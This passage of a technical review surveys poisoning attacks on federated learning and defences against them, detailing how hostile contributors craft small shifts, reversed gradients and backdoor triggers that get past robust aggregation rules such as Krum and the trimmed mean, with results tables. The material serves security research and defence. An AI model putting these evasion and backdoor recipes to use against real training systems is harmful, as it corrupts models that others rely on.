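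| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

With Krum, the model's accuracy was 20%, close to the 20.9% it reached when every contributor was hostile. This supports the geometric argument, because we would expect such a result if Krum chose a hostile report in almost every round. Krum was also the most sensitive to small numbers of attackers, and accuracy fell by 33% when only 5% of contributors were hostile. The four rules ranked in the same order on MNIST, with 12 of 51 contributors hostile and a shift of 1.5 standard deviations.

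The conference version, by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), adds CIFAR100, a benchmark with 100 classes. It reports that fewer than 25% of contributors were enough to degrade accuracy by 50% on all three datasets, and that the filters consistently selected the hostile contributors and discarded legitimate ones.

One reviewer called the experiments oversimplified because they covered only three models, all on small datasets, and a single distributed set-up. Another reviewer asked whether the 12 hostile contributors worked from their own data alone, which was unclear from the evaluation. The answer affects how practical the attack is. With 12 devices, the estimate of each mean is off by roughly 0.3 standard deviations, which is tolerable, but an attacker with two devices could only guess at it. The same reviewer pointed out that the paper didn't define how many devices make a "representative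 portion".

### Backdoors within the same margin

An attacker who wants a backdoor has no use for the largest possible shift. It needs a particular small change that teaches the model the trigger and otherwise leaves it alone. In *A Little Is Enough* the attacker finds this change by training its own copy of the model, starting from the estimated mean μ, to minimise

α · L_backdoor + (1 − α) · Σ_j ((w_j − μ_j)/(z·σ_j))²

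Here w_j is the value of parameter j, and L_backdoor measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's chosen answers. The sum penalises movement away from the mean, and the penalty for a parameter stays below 1 while the change is within z standard deviations. The constant α sets the balance between the two aims. After this training, the attacker moves any parameter outside the allowed range back to the edge of that range, and all the hostile contributors send the result.

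The experiments used 51 contributors, 12 of them hostile, with α and z both set to 0.2. In one test, the attackers wanted the model to give a single training image a wrong label, and it did so more than 95% of the time. In a second test, they used a visible trigger. In every round they took 1,000 random images, set the 5 × 5 block of pixels in the upper left corner to full brightness, and trained their copy of the model to assign all of these images to class 0. They then tested the trigger on other images.

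| Aggregation rule | Normal images, MNIST | Normal images, CIFAR10 | Trigger works, MNIST | Trigger works, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.1% | 59.6% | – | – |
| Averaging | 96.0% | 59.1% | 36.9% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3% | 55.6% | 100% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 95.2% | 52.5% | 100% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 95.3% | 51.9% | 99.9% | 84.3% |

On MNIST the backdoor lowered accuracy by less than one point under every rule, which no operator would notice. On CIFAR10 it lowered accuracy by four to eight points under the three robust rules. The paper argues that this drop would probably not raise suspicion either, if the operator is training for a new task and doesn't know what accuracy to expect. The 7.3% for averaging on CIFAR10 doesn't indicate a backdoor, because about a tenth of the images belong to class 0 anyway.

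### Why averaging did best and is still no defence

Averaging beat the robust rules in both sets of tests because it keeps every honest report. When 24% of contributors shift by 1.5 standard deviations, the average moves by 0.24 × 1.5 = 0.36 standard deviations. A filter that keeps mostly hostile reports lets through nearly the full 1.5. The robust rules discard reports to protect the model, but here they discard honest ones, which gives the remaining hostile reports more weight.

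This result counts against those filters on this attack, but it is weak evidence for averaging, because the restrained attackers were not targeting the average. When they raised z to 1 and α to 0.5 on MNIST, the trigger worked on 100% of images under averaging, and accuracy on normal images was still 95.6%. An easier option is for one hostile contributor to send a report large enough to take full control of an average, while the rest send the small shift. If the server uses a robust rule instead, the rule discards the large report, but the small shifts still carry out the attack.

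### An update that points uphill

Xie and colleagues started from the fact that a training step lowers the loss only if the update points less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient, a condition Krum's theorem also requires. The sign of the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, shows whether this holds. If it is negative, the angle is more than 90 degrees and even a tiny step raises the loss.

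An update can stay within a fixed distance of the honest average and still have the wrong sign. An error of 0.2 hardly matters while the true gradient is 5, but once training has reduced the gradient to 0.1, the same error can turn the update into −0.1, which increases the loss instead of reducing it. Honest reports stay noisy throughout training, so the error the filter permits does not have to shrink with the gradient, and the attack gets easier as the model improves.

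The attackers all send the same vector, −ε times the average of the honest reports. The best ε depends on the rule. Against the median it should be large, and Xie and colleagues give an example with a single parameter. Three honest contributors report −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers report −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which is an honest value, in line with the theory's guarantee, but has the opposite sign from the honest average.

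Hostile values below all the honest ones shift the median toward the low end of the honest range. With 25 contributors, 12 of them hostile, the median becomes the lowest of the 13 honest values. If the noise follows a bell curve, that value is on average 1.67 standard deviations below the true gradient, so the update has the wrong sign on average whenever the gradient is smaller than that. The paper's theorem requires the gradient to be smaller still, below about 0.29 standard deviations in every parameter.

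Krum would reject a large reversed vector, so an attacker facing Krum should use a small ε. In the paper's example, six honest contributors report 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average about 0.22, and three attackers all report −0.1. Krum scores each report by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, then returns the report with the lowest score. Each hostile report is identical to the other two, so two of its four distances are zero and its score is 0.0244. The best honest report, 0, scores 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1.

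A theorem also covers Krum, but only when n − 2f = 3 and there are more than 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2 honest contributors, meaning more than 884 for ε = 0.1. Xie and colleagues note that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in their experiments the attack defeated Krum with 14 honest contributors and 11 attackers. In that setting Krum compares each report with its 12 nearest neighbours, and ten of a hostile report's neighbours are copies of it.

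The experiments trained a small image network on CIFAR10 with 25 contributors, and results were averaged over ten runs. The attack began only after training had made some progress, in one case at the 100th pass through the data. With 12 attackers, the median failed whenever ε was positive. Training got stuck even at ε = 0, when the attackers sent only zeros. With 11 attackers, Krum failed at small ε and at ε = 1, but it withstood ε = 10.

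The last result explains why earlier tests found nothing wrong. Blanchard and colleagues had tried a reversed gradient against Krum too, but they scaled it to a large length, the kind of attack Krum handles best. An attack on the median has to put all the hostile values on one side of the honest ones. The median's earlier tests used flipped labels, which probably scattered the hostile gradients on both sides, where they partly cancel.

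The evidence is narrower than that of *A Little Is Enough* because between 44% and 48% of the contributors were hostile, close to the claimed limit of either rule, and the attackers knew every honest report of the round. The two attacks rely on much the same idea, though. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), which still counted both among the state of the art, expresses them in one formula, with every hostile contributor sending ḡ + ζ·a. Here ḡ is an estimate of the true gradient, a is a direction and ζ is a number. In one attack, a is the list of standard deviations, up to its sign. In the other, a is −ḡ, so ζ = 1.1 yields −0.1·ḡ.

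### Broken assumptions or broken theorems?

The NeurIPS reviewers disagreed about what the paper by Baruch and her co-authors had shown. One, playing devil's advocate, summarized it as "outside their working hypothesis, mainstream defense mechanisms do not work" and asked whether this was a tautology. The reviewer complained that the paper said too little about that hypothesis, which is that honest reports vary little enough for robust statistics to work.

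Krum's theorem applies only if the true gradient is many times as long as the typical error of an honest report. With 51 contributors and 12 attackers, the formula of Blanchard and colleagues puts that factor at about 23.5. If the condition held, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations in every parameter would be at most 6% of the gradient's length and would turn the update by less than four degrees, which would barely affect training. But accuracy collapsed, which implies that the honest reports varied far too much for the theorem to apply.

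The same goes for the reversed gradient. With 25 contributors and 11 attackers, the factor is about 58.6. If the gradient were that much longer than the noise, a report of −0.1 times the gradient would lie about 64 times the typical honest error away from the honest average, and Krum would reject it. Xie and colleagues claim at one point to break both rules even where the assumptions of the original papers hold. This can't be right for Krum, because its theorem guarantees the positive inner product that they say is missing. Elsewhere they say, more carefully, that the earlier guarantees are not wrong and that Krum's condition must eventually fail as the gradient approaches zero.

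The criticism is stronger for the median. An update can satisfy a bound on distance and still point in a direction that increases the loss, so the theorem's guarantee was too weak for this purpose. The robustness coefficient κ, which came later, has the same limitation. A report that is one standard deviation off in every parameter has a squared error equal to the honest spread, well within the proven bound for Krum with 50 contributors and ten attackers, which allows up to 7.8 times the spread.

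So neither paper refuted a theorem. The theorems assume that honest contributions vary little relative to the size of the gradient, and that assumption failed. Differences between contributors' data did not cause the failure, since the attack in *A Little Is Enough* relies on everyone drawing from the same distribution. There is also a reasonable answer to the charge of tautology. The rules' inventors had proposed them for training neural networks, and Bulyan's inventors had tested it on the same two datasets. Whether honest contributors agree closely enough on MNIST is a fact about training that nobody could have deduced from the theorems.

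A second reviewer objected to the claim that all existing defences assume that changes about as large as the spread among honest reports can do no harm. The paper had overlooked DRACO, a 2018 scheme that assumes nothing about how hostile reports behave. In DRACO, several contributors repeat the same computation so that the server can compare their answers. The reviewer asked whether the attack breaks DRACO and, if not, whether DRACO is the right solution. The objection is sound, and the experiments cover only the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. A third reviewer, who liked the paper, similarly corrected the claim that the attack goes unnoticed whichever defence the server chooses. The summary that NeurIPS (2019) published with its decision called the attack strong and useful, but asked for an explicit threat model, since some of the methods attacked may still be robust in their original setting.

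That original setting is rare in practice because honest contributors often hold different kinds of data. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) gives the example of hospitals that specialise in certain diseases. Each hospital's training favours the conditions it sees most, so the updates differ widely even though every hospital is honest.

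## How much does an attacker gain by knowing the rule?

The shift in *A Little Is Enough* depends on how many contributors are hostile but not on the server's rule, whereas a reversed gradient needs a different length for each rule. Testing an attack designed for one rule against another is one way to measure how much an attacker gains by knowing the rule. Fang and colleagues did this with attacks they computed separately for each rule.

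### Attacks computed for one rule

In an honest round, some parameters of the model would go up and others down. Let s be the list of these directions, +1 or −1 for each parameter. Let w be the model the server would compute if everyone were honest, and w′ the model it computes under attack. The attacker chooses its f reports to make

sᵀ(w − w′)

as large as possible. This expression adds up how far the attack has pushed each parameter back against the direction of honest training. The rule matters because w′ is the rule's output on honest and hostile reports together, so a report that the rule discards achieves nothing.

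Krum outputs a single report, so the attacker has to get one of its own selected. To build that report, the attacker takes the model the server last sent out and moves every parameter by the same amount λ in the harmful direction. The other hostile devices send nearly identical reports to serve as near neighbours, but not exact copies, which a server could easily spot. The attacker starts with an upper bound on λ and halves it until a simulated Krum selects the report. Attacking the trimmed mean or the median requires no search. The attacker sends values below the lowest honest value for each parameter that honest training would raise, and above the highest for each one it would lower.

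An attacker with full knowledge reads s and the extreme values from the honest reports, while one with partial knowledge sees only its own devices and has to estimate both from them. Against the trimmed mean, the attacker with partial knowledge sends values three to four standard deviations from its devices' average. If the honest values follow a bell curve, the values it sends lie beyond all 80 of them at least 90% of the time.

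Fang and colleagues tested both attackers with 100 contributors, 20 of them hostile, and moderately heterogeneous data. Each cell below gives the model's error rate with no attack, with a partial-knowledge attacker and with a full-knowledge attacker. All the models are neural networks except the one in the top row.

| Task | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 0.14 / 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.12 / 0.23 / 0.52 | 0.13 / 0.19 / 0.29 |
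| MNIST | 0.11 / 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.06 / 0.14 / 0.23 | 0.06 / 0.28 / 0.32 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.16 / 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.26 / 0.28 | 0.09 / 0.21 / 0.29 |
| CH-MNIST (tissue samples) | 0.29 / 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.17 / 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.17 / 0.57 / 0.63 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.03 / 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.02 / 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.03 / 0.17 / 0.18 |

In 11 of the 15 cases, the attacker with partial knowledge did more than 80% of the damage that an attacker with full knowledge did. Twenty devices are a large enough sample for most purposes. In one test against the trimmed mean, the attacker correctly guessed the direction of 76% of the parameters.

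### When the attacker prepares for the wrong rule

Fang and colleagues then ran the partial-knowledge attacks against rules they were not built for, using logistic regression on MNIST.

| | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Attack built for Krum | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Attack built for trimmed mean | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The attack built for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum because its reports were too far from the honest ones. Suppose honest values of each parameter have a variance of 1. The squared distance between two honest reports is then about 2 per parameter, while the squared distance between an honest report and one 3.5 standard deviations out is about 13. Krum adds up the squared distances to the 78 nearest neighbours, so an honest report scores about 156 per parameter and a hostile one about 790, even with 19 other hostile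 reports close by. The attack built for Krum has to stay closer to the honest reports, so it gets past every rule but shifts the results of the other rules much less.

So by this measure, a server using Krum would have lost 56 points of accuracy to an attacker that guessed the rule correctly and nothing to one that expected the trimmed mean. This is the best case for secrecy in the paper. Secrecy helped the median far less, because the wrong attack still lowered its accuracy by 5 points, compared with 7 for the attack built for the trimmed mean, which the paper also uses against the median.

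An attacker who knows only part of a defence can do worse than one who is wrong about all of it. Fang and colleagues also tried a check that removes the 20 reports that most increase the model's loss on 100 clean examples. Adding it to the trimmed mean completely stopped the attack built for the trimmed mean and brought the error back to 0.12. The attack built for Krum still raised the error to 0.18, more than the 0.15 it had caused without the check, probably because the check removed honest reports.

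### Attacks that do not need the rule

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), separated knowledge of the rule from knowledge of the honest reports, which gives four attackers.

| | Sees the honest reports | Sees only its own devices |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the rule | "agr-updates" | "agr-only" |
| Does not know the rule | "updates-only" | "agnostic" |

All four send the average of the honest reports they can see, plus γ times a fixed harmful direction. The paper tests three directions: the reverse of the average, the reverse of its signs, and the negated list of standard deviations. The attacker then searches for the largest useful γ. If it knows the rule, it simulates the rule, lowers γ until its reports get through, and then adjusts γ in ever smaller steps until it finds the limit. Fang and colleagues' attacker halved λ until one worked and stopped there, so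 it could leave almost half of the permitted deviation unused.

An attacker that does not know the rule needs another limit on how far its report can deviate, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr base one on the honest reports. In their Min-Max attack, the hostile report may be no farther from any honest report than the two most distant honest reports are from each other. In Min-Sum, the sum of its squared distances to the honest reports may not exceed the largest such sum for any honest report. If the honest contributors are all alike, both limits let the hostile report deviate about as far as a typical honest report does, or roughly one standard deviation in every parameter. With 50 contributors, ten of them hostile, the formula in *A Little Is Enough* allows only about a quarter of that.

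The results table in *Manipulating the Byzantine* includes attacks on one rule, Bulyan, using CIFAR10 and a network called AlexNet. When attackers could see the honest reports, the tailored attack lowered accuracy by 45.6 points and the agnostic one by 44.5, a difference of about one point. When they couldn't, the tailored attack lowered accuracy by 34.6 points and the agnostic one by 41.1. The paper's introduction also gives the 45.6 and 44.5 figures, but describes them as results for attackers who can't see the honest reports.

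The next table shows how many points of accuracy the model loses under each of the seven defences when the attacker sees only its own devices. Ten of the 50 contributors were hostile. AFA (adaptive federated averaging) drops reports whose direction differs too much from that of a weighted average. The last defence is a version of Fang and colleagues' check on clean examples.

| Defence | Fang and colleagues' attack | New tailored attack | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
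|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 19.8 | 43.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 |
| MultiKrum | 11.2 | 35.3 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| Bulyan | 11.8 | 34.6 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 12.9 | 45.0 | 38.7 | 27.9 |
| Median | 12.6 | 39.1 | 34.1 | 39.5 |
| AFA | 6.1 | 46.8 | 22.2 | 16.0 |
| Check on clean examples | 8.5 | 56.0 | 42.1 | 19.9 |
| Average | 11.8 | 42.8 | 31.9 | 29.3 |

Knowing the rule added an average of 11 points of damage over Min-Max, which doesn't use the rule. Seeing the honest reports as well would have added only about two more. But Min-Max did almost three times as much damage as Fang and colleagues' older attack, which does use the rule. In these tests, the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, which doesn't need the rule either, did 17 points of damage on average, compared with 11.8 for Fang and colleagues' attack. So keeping the rule secret in 2020 could have weakened Fang and colleagues' attack,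 but not the more damaging one from *A Little Is Enough*, and a year later Min-Max did nearly twice as much damage as that.

### Where the gap stays wide

Most filters rely on the assumption that hostile reports lie far from the others, so an attacker whose reports stay close to the rest can expect to get past most filters without knowing which one is in use. If this explains the results, knowing the rule should help an attacker most against defences with a weakness that other filters don't share.

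AFA fits this prediction. It compares the directions of reports and ignores their length, and an attacker who doesn't know this will keep its reports shorter than necessary. The tailored attack lowered accuracy by 46.8 points, compared with 22.2 for Min-Max. When the server drew only ten of the 50 contributors each round, the gap widened, with drops of 36.7 and 3.6 points respectively.

The check on clean examples can miss hostile reports that are enormous. It scores each report by computing the model with and without it, using the trimmed mean both times. The trimmed mean discards enormous reports either way, so all reports score almost the same and some hostile ones survive. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping habits, this attack caused a loss of 89.2 points, compared with 8.5 for the better agnostic attack. No agnostic attacker would send such large reports, because nearly every other filter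 would reject them. The size of the gap is probably misleading, though. Fang and colleagues intended the server to put the surviving reports through a robust rule, which should stop reports of that size. The 89-point loss suggests that the tested version averaged them instead.

Krum's 13-point gap is partly due to the choice of direction. On CIFAR10, the standard-deviation direction works best against every rule tested except Krum, where reversing the average works better. An attacker that doesn't know the rule picks the direction that works against most rules, which is the wrong one for Krum. It can choose in advance by simulating a small federation on its own devices. The best direction also depends heavily on the task. Under Krum, reversing the average reduced accuracy on Purchase to the level of random guessing but increased accuracy on MNIST by 4.7 points.

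For the remaining rules, the gap is small or negative. Across all seven defences and five combinations of data and model, the better agnostic attack beat the tailored one in 13 of 35 cases and tied in one. On FEMNIST with MultiKrum, the agnostic attack had an impact of 79.5 points, compared with 57.1 for the tailored one. An attacker who knows the rule can still use the agnostic attack, so knowing the rule can't be a disadvantage, and these cases show that the tailored search was not finding the best attack. Some of the smaller differences are noise. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr averaged three runs and found that Min-Max did 3.9 points better against MultiKrum when it couldn't see the honest reports than when it could, which they attributed to chance.

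The comparison also slightly overstates how well the agnostic attacker does, because it uses the better of Min-Max and Min-Sum for each defence, and choosing between them requires knowing the defence. Against Krum, an attacker who had settled on Min-Max would have caused a drop of only 13.7 points.

### Drawing the rule at random

A server can go further than hiding its rule by drawing a new one at random each round. *MixTailor* (Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker knows the whole pool of rules but not which one will be used, because the server draws it only after the reports have arrived. Its theorem requires the update, averaged over the possible draws, to point less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient. If the rules that an attack defeats can push the model back three times as hard as the others push it forward, this condition is guaranteed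 only if the attack defeats fewer than a quarter of the pool.

One experiment on MNIST chose the filtering rule at random from a pool of 64 variants of Krum, the median, the geometric median and Bulyan, with 12 contributors, two of them hostile. Each round, the attacker guessed a rule from the pool, tried four lengths of reversed gradient against it and sent the most harmful. Accuracy was about 92%, compared with 85–87% for the median alone and 83–85% for Krum alone when the attacker knew which one it faced. Averaging only the honest reports gave 97.6%, so randomising recovered roughly half of the accuracy lost to the attack.

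A pool like this is a good defense against reversed gradients, because no single gradient length works well against both Krum and the median. It should help much less against Min-Max, which is designed to pass every rule at once. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues argue that finding an attack on many rules at once is computationally hard. That may be true of the best such attack, but Min-Max needs only the distances between reports. They also say the method is not designed to stop backdoors.

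Even where it works, a random draw protects a server only from its worst rule. The paper reports that under each attack, the mixture beat the worst rule in the pool but lost to at least one other. In Fang and colleagues' transfer table, if a server draws Krum, the trimmed mean or the median with equal probability and the damage simply averages, the attack built for Krum would add 0.21 to the error, compared with 0.56 for a server that always used Krum. But a server that openly used the median every round would see its error rise by at most 0.07 under either attack in the table. The averaging assumption is pessimistic, since honest rounds can repair some of the damage in between, but it would have to be badly wrong for the random draw to beat the median.

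*Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) proposes hiding the pool as well. An attacker who knows the pool can find the attack that does the most damage on average and use it every round. An attacker who doesn't know the pool has to choose blindly, so the expected damage is the average over attacks instead of the maximum. In the same three-rule example, an attacker choosing blindly between the two attacks would add 0.14 on average instead of 0.21.

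Their experiments on FEMNIST and CIFAR10 support the ordering. With 200 contributors, up to 10% of them hostile, a hidden random pool lost less accuracy to tailored attacks than a known random pool or any fixed, known rule. Another version did even better by favouring the rule whose output most resembled an update computed on trusted reference data. That improvement comes from the trusted data, so it is weak evidence about the effect of secrecy.

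The theory behind the hidden pool is weak. Its inequality holds for any server, because an average can never exceed a maximum. It also gives no protection against an attacker that finds the most damaging attack by trying several. Zhao and colleagues concede that an attacker may identify a fixed secret rule after enough attempts, so they recommend changing the rule every round.

### Learning from what gets through

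Instead of identifying the rule, an attacker can just check whether its last report had any effect, because the server sends out the new model every round.

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, built an untargeted attack, PoisonedFL, on this signal. They noticed that earlier attacks often undo their own work by changing direction between rounds. Late in training, Fang and colleagues' attack reversed its push on more than 40% of the parameters from one round to the next. PoisonedFL instead picks a random direction for each parameter at the start and keeps pushing that way throughout training. To judge how hard to push, it counts how many parameters have moved in the chosen directions over the last 50 rounds. In a model with a million parameters, chance would give about 500,000, and a count above roughly 501,200 would occur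 by chance less than 1% of the time. If the count is below that threshold, the attacker concludes that the filter is removing its reports and reduces their length by 30%.

About 1,200 extra parameters out of a million are enough for the test to reveal that something is getting through. The attacker doesn't need to know the rule or have any honest data, so its devices can be fakes running on a laptop. With one fake device for every five genuine ones, PoisonedFL raised the error by between 16 and 91 points across five datasets, each tested with eight defences and with plain averaging. In 29 of the 45 cases, the final model was close to random guessing or worse. In most cases, PoisonedFL also did more damage than older attacks that could see every honest report, which suggests that pushing consistently mattered more than knowing what the honest devices had sent.

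The same idea works for backdoors. In McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, the attacker trains six small models on its own data, three with the backdoor and three without, and then a classifier that tells the two kinds apart by their answers to images with the trigger. It applies this classifier to each new global model to estimate whether the backdoor has got in. Its own training minimises

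L_poison + α · L_distance

where L_poison measures how far the backdoor is from working and L_distance how far the attacker's model is from the last global model. The weight α is 1 minus the recent estimate. When the filter seems to be rejecting its reports, the attacker makes them more ordinary, and when they seem to be getting through, it concentrates on the backdoor.

The tests used ten contributors with similar data, one of them hostile, and all ten took part in every round. The table shows how often the trigger worked with ordinary data poisoning and with this attack.

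| Rule | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.2% → 99.8% | 3.1% → 100% |
| MultiKrum | 0.4% → 99.2% | 1.4% → 83.0% |
| Bulyan | 0.0% → 96.1% | 0.8% → 82.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 28.4% → 26.2% | 23.1% → 37.4% |
| Median | 24.3% → 20.4% | 18.4% → 29.4% |
| Geometric median | 99.8% → 98.0% | 43.4% → 45.7% |

The attack is most effective against rules that accept or reject whole reports, because the attacker is then looking for something close to a yes-or-no answer. The median and the trimmed mean take a bit of each report, so its effect is harder to detect, and the attacker gained little or nothing against them. McGaughey and colleagues give the same explanation. The geometric median had hardly stopped the ordinary attack in the first place.

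The tests make the attacker look better informed than described, for two reasons. First, the figures use whichever of three distance measures worked best against each rule, and an attacker who didn't know the rule could not have made that choice in advance. On CIFAR10, Huber loss achieved at least 82% against Krum, MultiKrum and Bulyan, while cosine similarity stayed below 4% against all three. Second, the ordinary attack makes no attempt to look normal, so the table doesn't separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of camouflage.

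### What secrecy still buys

An attacker can learn from feedback only if it sees the model repeatedly and can change what it sends. Federated learning allows both by design. Someone who poisons a fixed dataset before training starts can do neither, and has to guess the filter or use an attack that passes most filters. Keeping the filter secret helps more in that case, at least until the developer trains another model with the same filter and accepts data from the same people.

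Choosing the rule at random from a pool comes closer to satisfying Kerckhoffs's principle than hiding the rule does, because a draw made after the reports arrive cannot leak in time to help the attacker. Random draws help only to the extent that the rules in the pool have different weaknesses.

Relying on secrecy can also lead an operator to choose the wrong filter. In the CIFAR10 results with AlexNet, the Min-Max attack reduced accuracy by 13.7 points under Krum, the smallest drop among the seven defences. An operator who kept its filter secret and tested it only against Min-Max would therefore have picked Krum. But when the attacker knew the rule, accuracy under Krum fell from 53.5% to 10.4%, about the level of random guessing.

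## Which repairs have held up?

The older rules evaluate each round separately and can compare a report only with others from that round. Some repairs remove one of these limits by keeping a history of each contributor, using trusted reference data, or having several workers do the same computation. Others keep both limits and are designed to make the comparison more sensitive.

### Averaging each contributor over time

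The shift in *A Little Is Enough* hides in the honest noise of a single round, but it becomes visible over many rounds because it always points the same way. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that a server can't afford to ignore this. Their theorem covers every training method that would give the same result if someone shuffled the reports among the contributors each round. Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and both kinds of median belong here, since none of them tracks who sent what. For any such method there is a bowl-shaped training problem on which the expected loss stays above its minimum by at least a constant times

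(f/n) · σ²/μ

however long training lasts. Here σ² is the variance of honest gradients and μ measures how steeply the bowl curves.

The repair is worker momentum, the running average of gradients that each contributor sends:

m_i ← β · m_i + (1 − β) · g_i

where g_i is the new gradient and β is a number close to 1. Honest noise partly cancels inside the average, but a constant push does not. Take the earlier example of a parameter with a true gradient of 0.01 and honest reports that vary by 0.05. If the true gradient changes slowly, β = 0.9 cuts the variation to about 0.011 and β = 0.99 cuts it to about 0.0035. Attackers can still shift their reports by one standard deviation, but the standard deviation is now smaller. Without momentum, such a shift turned the update into −0.04. With β = 0.9 the update is about −0.0015, and with β = 0.99 it is about 0.0065, which has the right sign again.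 The drawback is that a high β fills each report with gradients from old versions of the model, so the theory pairs higher momentum with shorter training steps.

The proof that momentum removes noise from the error floor assumes that the same contributors are hostile throughout. If different contributors could turn hostile each round, the lower bound above would apply to every method. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance so that an attacker can't keep returning under new names. Phones would still be difficult, because a server that samples a small fraction of its devices each round rarely gets enough updates from any one phone to build a useful average.

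The same paper introduced an aggregation rule called centred clipping. The server starts from the previous round's update v and computes

v + (1/n) · Σ_i (x_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖x_i − v‖)

The server pulls any report farther than τ from v in to distance τ, then averages all the reports. As a result, f hostile reports out of n can move the result by at most τ·f/n. In the ten-report example, with v = 1.0 and τ = 0.2, the rule returns 0.96 whether the two attackers send −100 or 0.8. It also takes little computation, since it compares each report with v rather than with every other report.

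Keeping every report avoids a fault that some older rules have even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues split a version of MNIST among 16 contributors, with half the images in one class, a quarter in the next, and so on. Each gradient came from a single image. Krum, the median and the geometric median reached only about 75% accuracy, the share of the two largest classes, because gradients from the rare classes always looked like outliers. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean were not limited in this way.

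In the attack tests, 25 contributors trained a network on CIFAR10. Eleven of them were hostile in the reversed-gradient attack, and five were hostile in the other attacks. Momentum generally helped every rule, and centred clipping did best in almost every test. Centred clipping nearly matched training without attackers against both the reversed gradient and the small shift.

The proven guarantee is far weaker than these results. It covers at most 10% hostile contributors and allows a squared error of 4,000 · (f/n) · ρ², where ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest reports. At 10% that is 400ρ², though the authors did not try to tighten the constants. Choosing the radius τ is also a practical concern, because it should match a spread that changes during training. The paper reports stable accuracy for τ from 0.1 to 1,000. But a radius of 1,000 probably clips nothing, which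 would reduce the rule to plain averaging, so clipping may not have mattered much in that test.

### Mixing reports before filtering them

Momentum reduces noise but not systematic differences between contributors. Suppose half of the contributors report 1 and half report −1. The average is 0, but a rule that selects a typical report returns 1 or −1. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proposed averaging the reports in small random groups, or buckets, and giving the bucket averages to an ordinary robust rule. If each bucket holds two reports, about half of the buckets in this example average to 0.

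Averaging reports in buckets of size s divides the variance by s, but it can also multiply the hostile share by s, because one hostile report contaminates its whole bucket. If ten of 50 contributors are hostile, up to ten of the 25 pairs can be contaminated, raising the hostile share from 20% to as much as 40%. The paper's theorem therefore limits the bucket size. With 20% hostile contributors, it allows pairs for the geometric median but no bucketing for Krum.

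The paper also introduced the mimic attack, in which every hostile contributor copies the same honest one. Checking reports individually can't filter out this attack because each hostile report matches an honest one, but the server ends up counting one contributor's report several times. The table gives accuracy on MNIST, without and then with buckets of two, when contributors held different kinds of data. In the mimic attack, five of the 25 contributors were hostile.

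| Rule | Imbalanced classes, no attackers | Balanced classes, mimic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.8% → 98.7% | 92.7% → 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% → 93.3% | 37.3% → 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% → 95.6% | 64.3% → 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% → 97.3% | 78.9% → 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% → 98.8% | 91.5% → 92.6% |

Copying does damage when a rule discards unusual reports, but it barely affects an average, which still counts every other report. STRIKE, an attack from 2025, exploits the same weakness without exact copies. The attacker looks for a dense group of honest reports that differ from the average because their data is skewed, and places its own reports inside that group.

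*Fixing by Mixing* proposed nearest-neighbour mixing in place of the random buckets. The server replaces each report with the average of the n − f reports closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. If two of the ten contributors in the running example send −100, the eight reports closest to each honest report are the eight honest ones, so every honest report becomes exactly 1.0. The amount of computation is comparable to Krum's, since the server again has to measure the distance between every pair of reports.

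If the original rule has robustness coefficient κ, the mixed version has one of at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

This bound goes to zero as attackers become rare, which Krum and the geometric median cannot achieve alone. But once more than a ninth of the contributors are hostile, the bound is larger than the original κ, so it proves no improvement. The experimental results were better than the bound guarantees. The authors trained on MNIST with 17 contributors, four of them hostile, and gave the honest ones very different data. They tested five attacks, including strengthened versions of the small shift and the reversed gradient. The table shows each rule's accuracy under the attack that hurt it most.

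| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Mixing raised the trimmed mean's worst accuracy by more than 50 points, which is surprising because that rule's κ was already of the best possible order when attackers are a clear minority. κ is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy here. Bucketing made the geometric median worse, probably because it spread the hostile reports over more of the inputs. Even 79% is 19 points below the accuracy of averaging with no attackers. None of the five attacks targeted the mixing step itself, so these figures may overstate how well mixing works.

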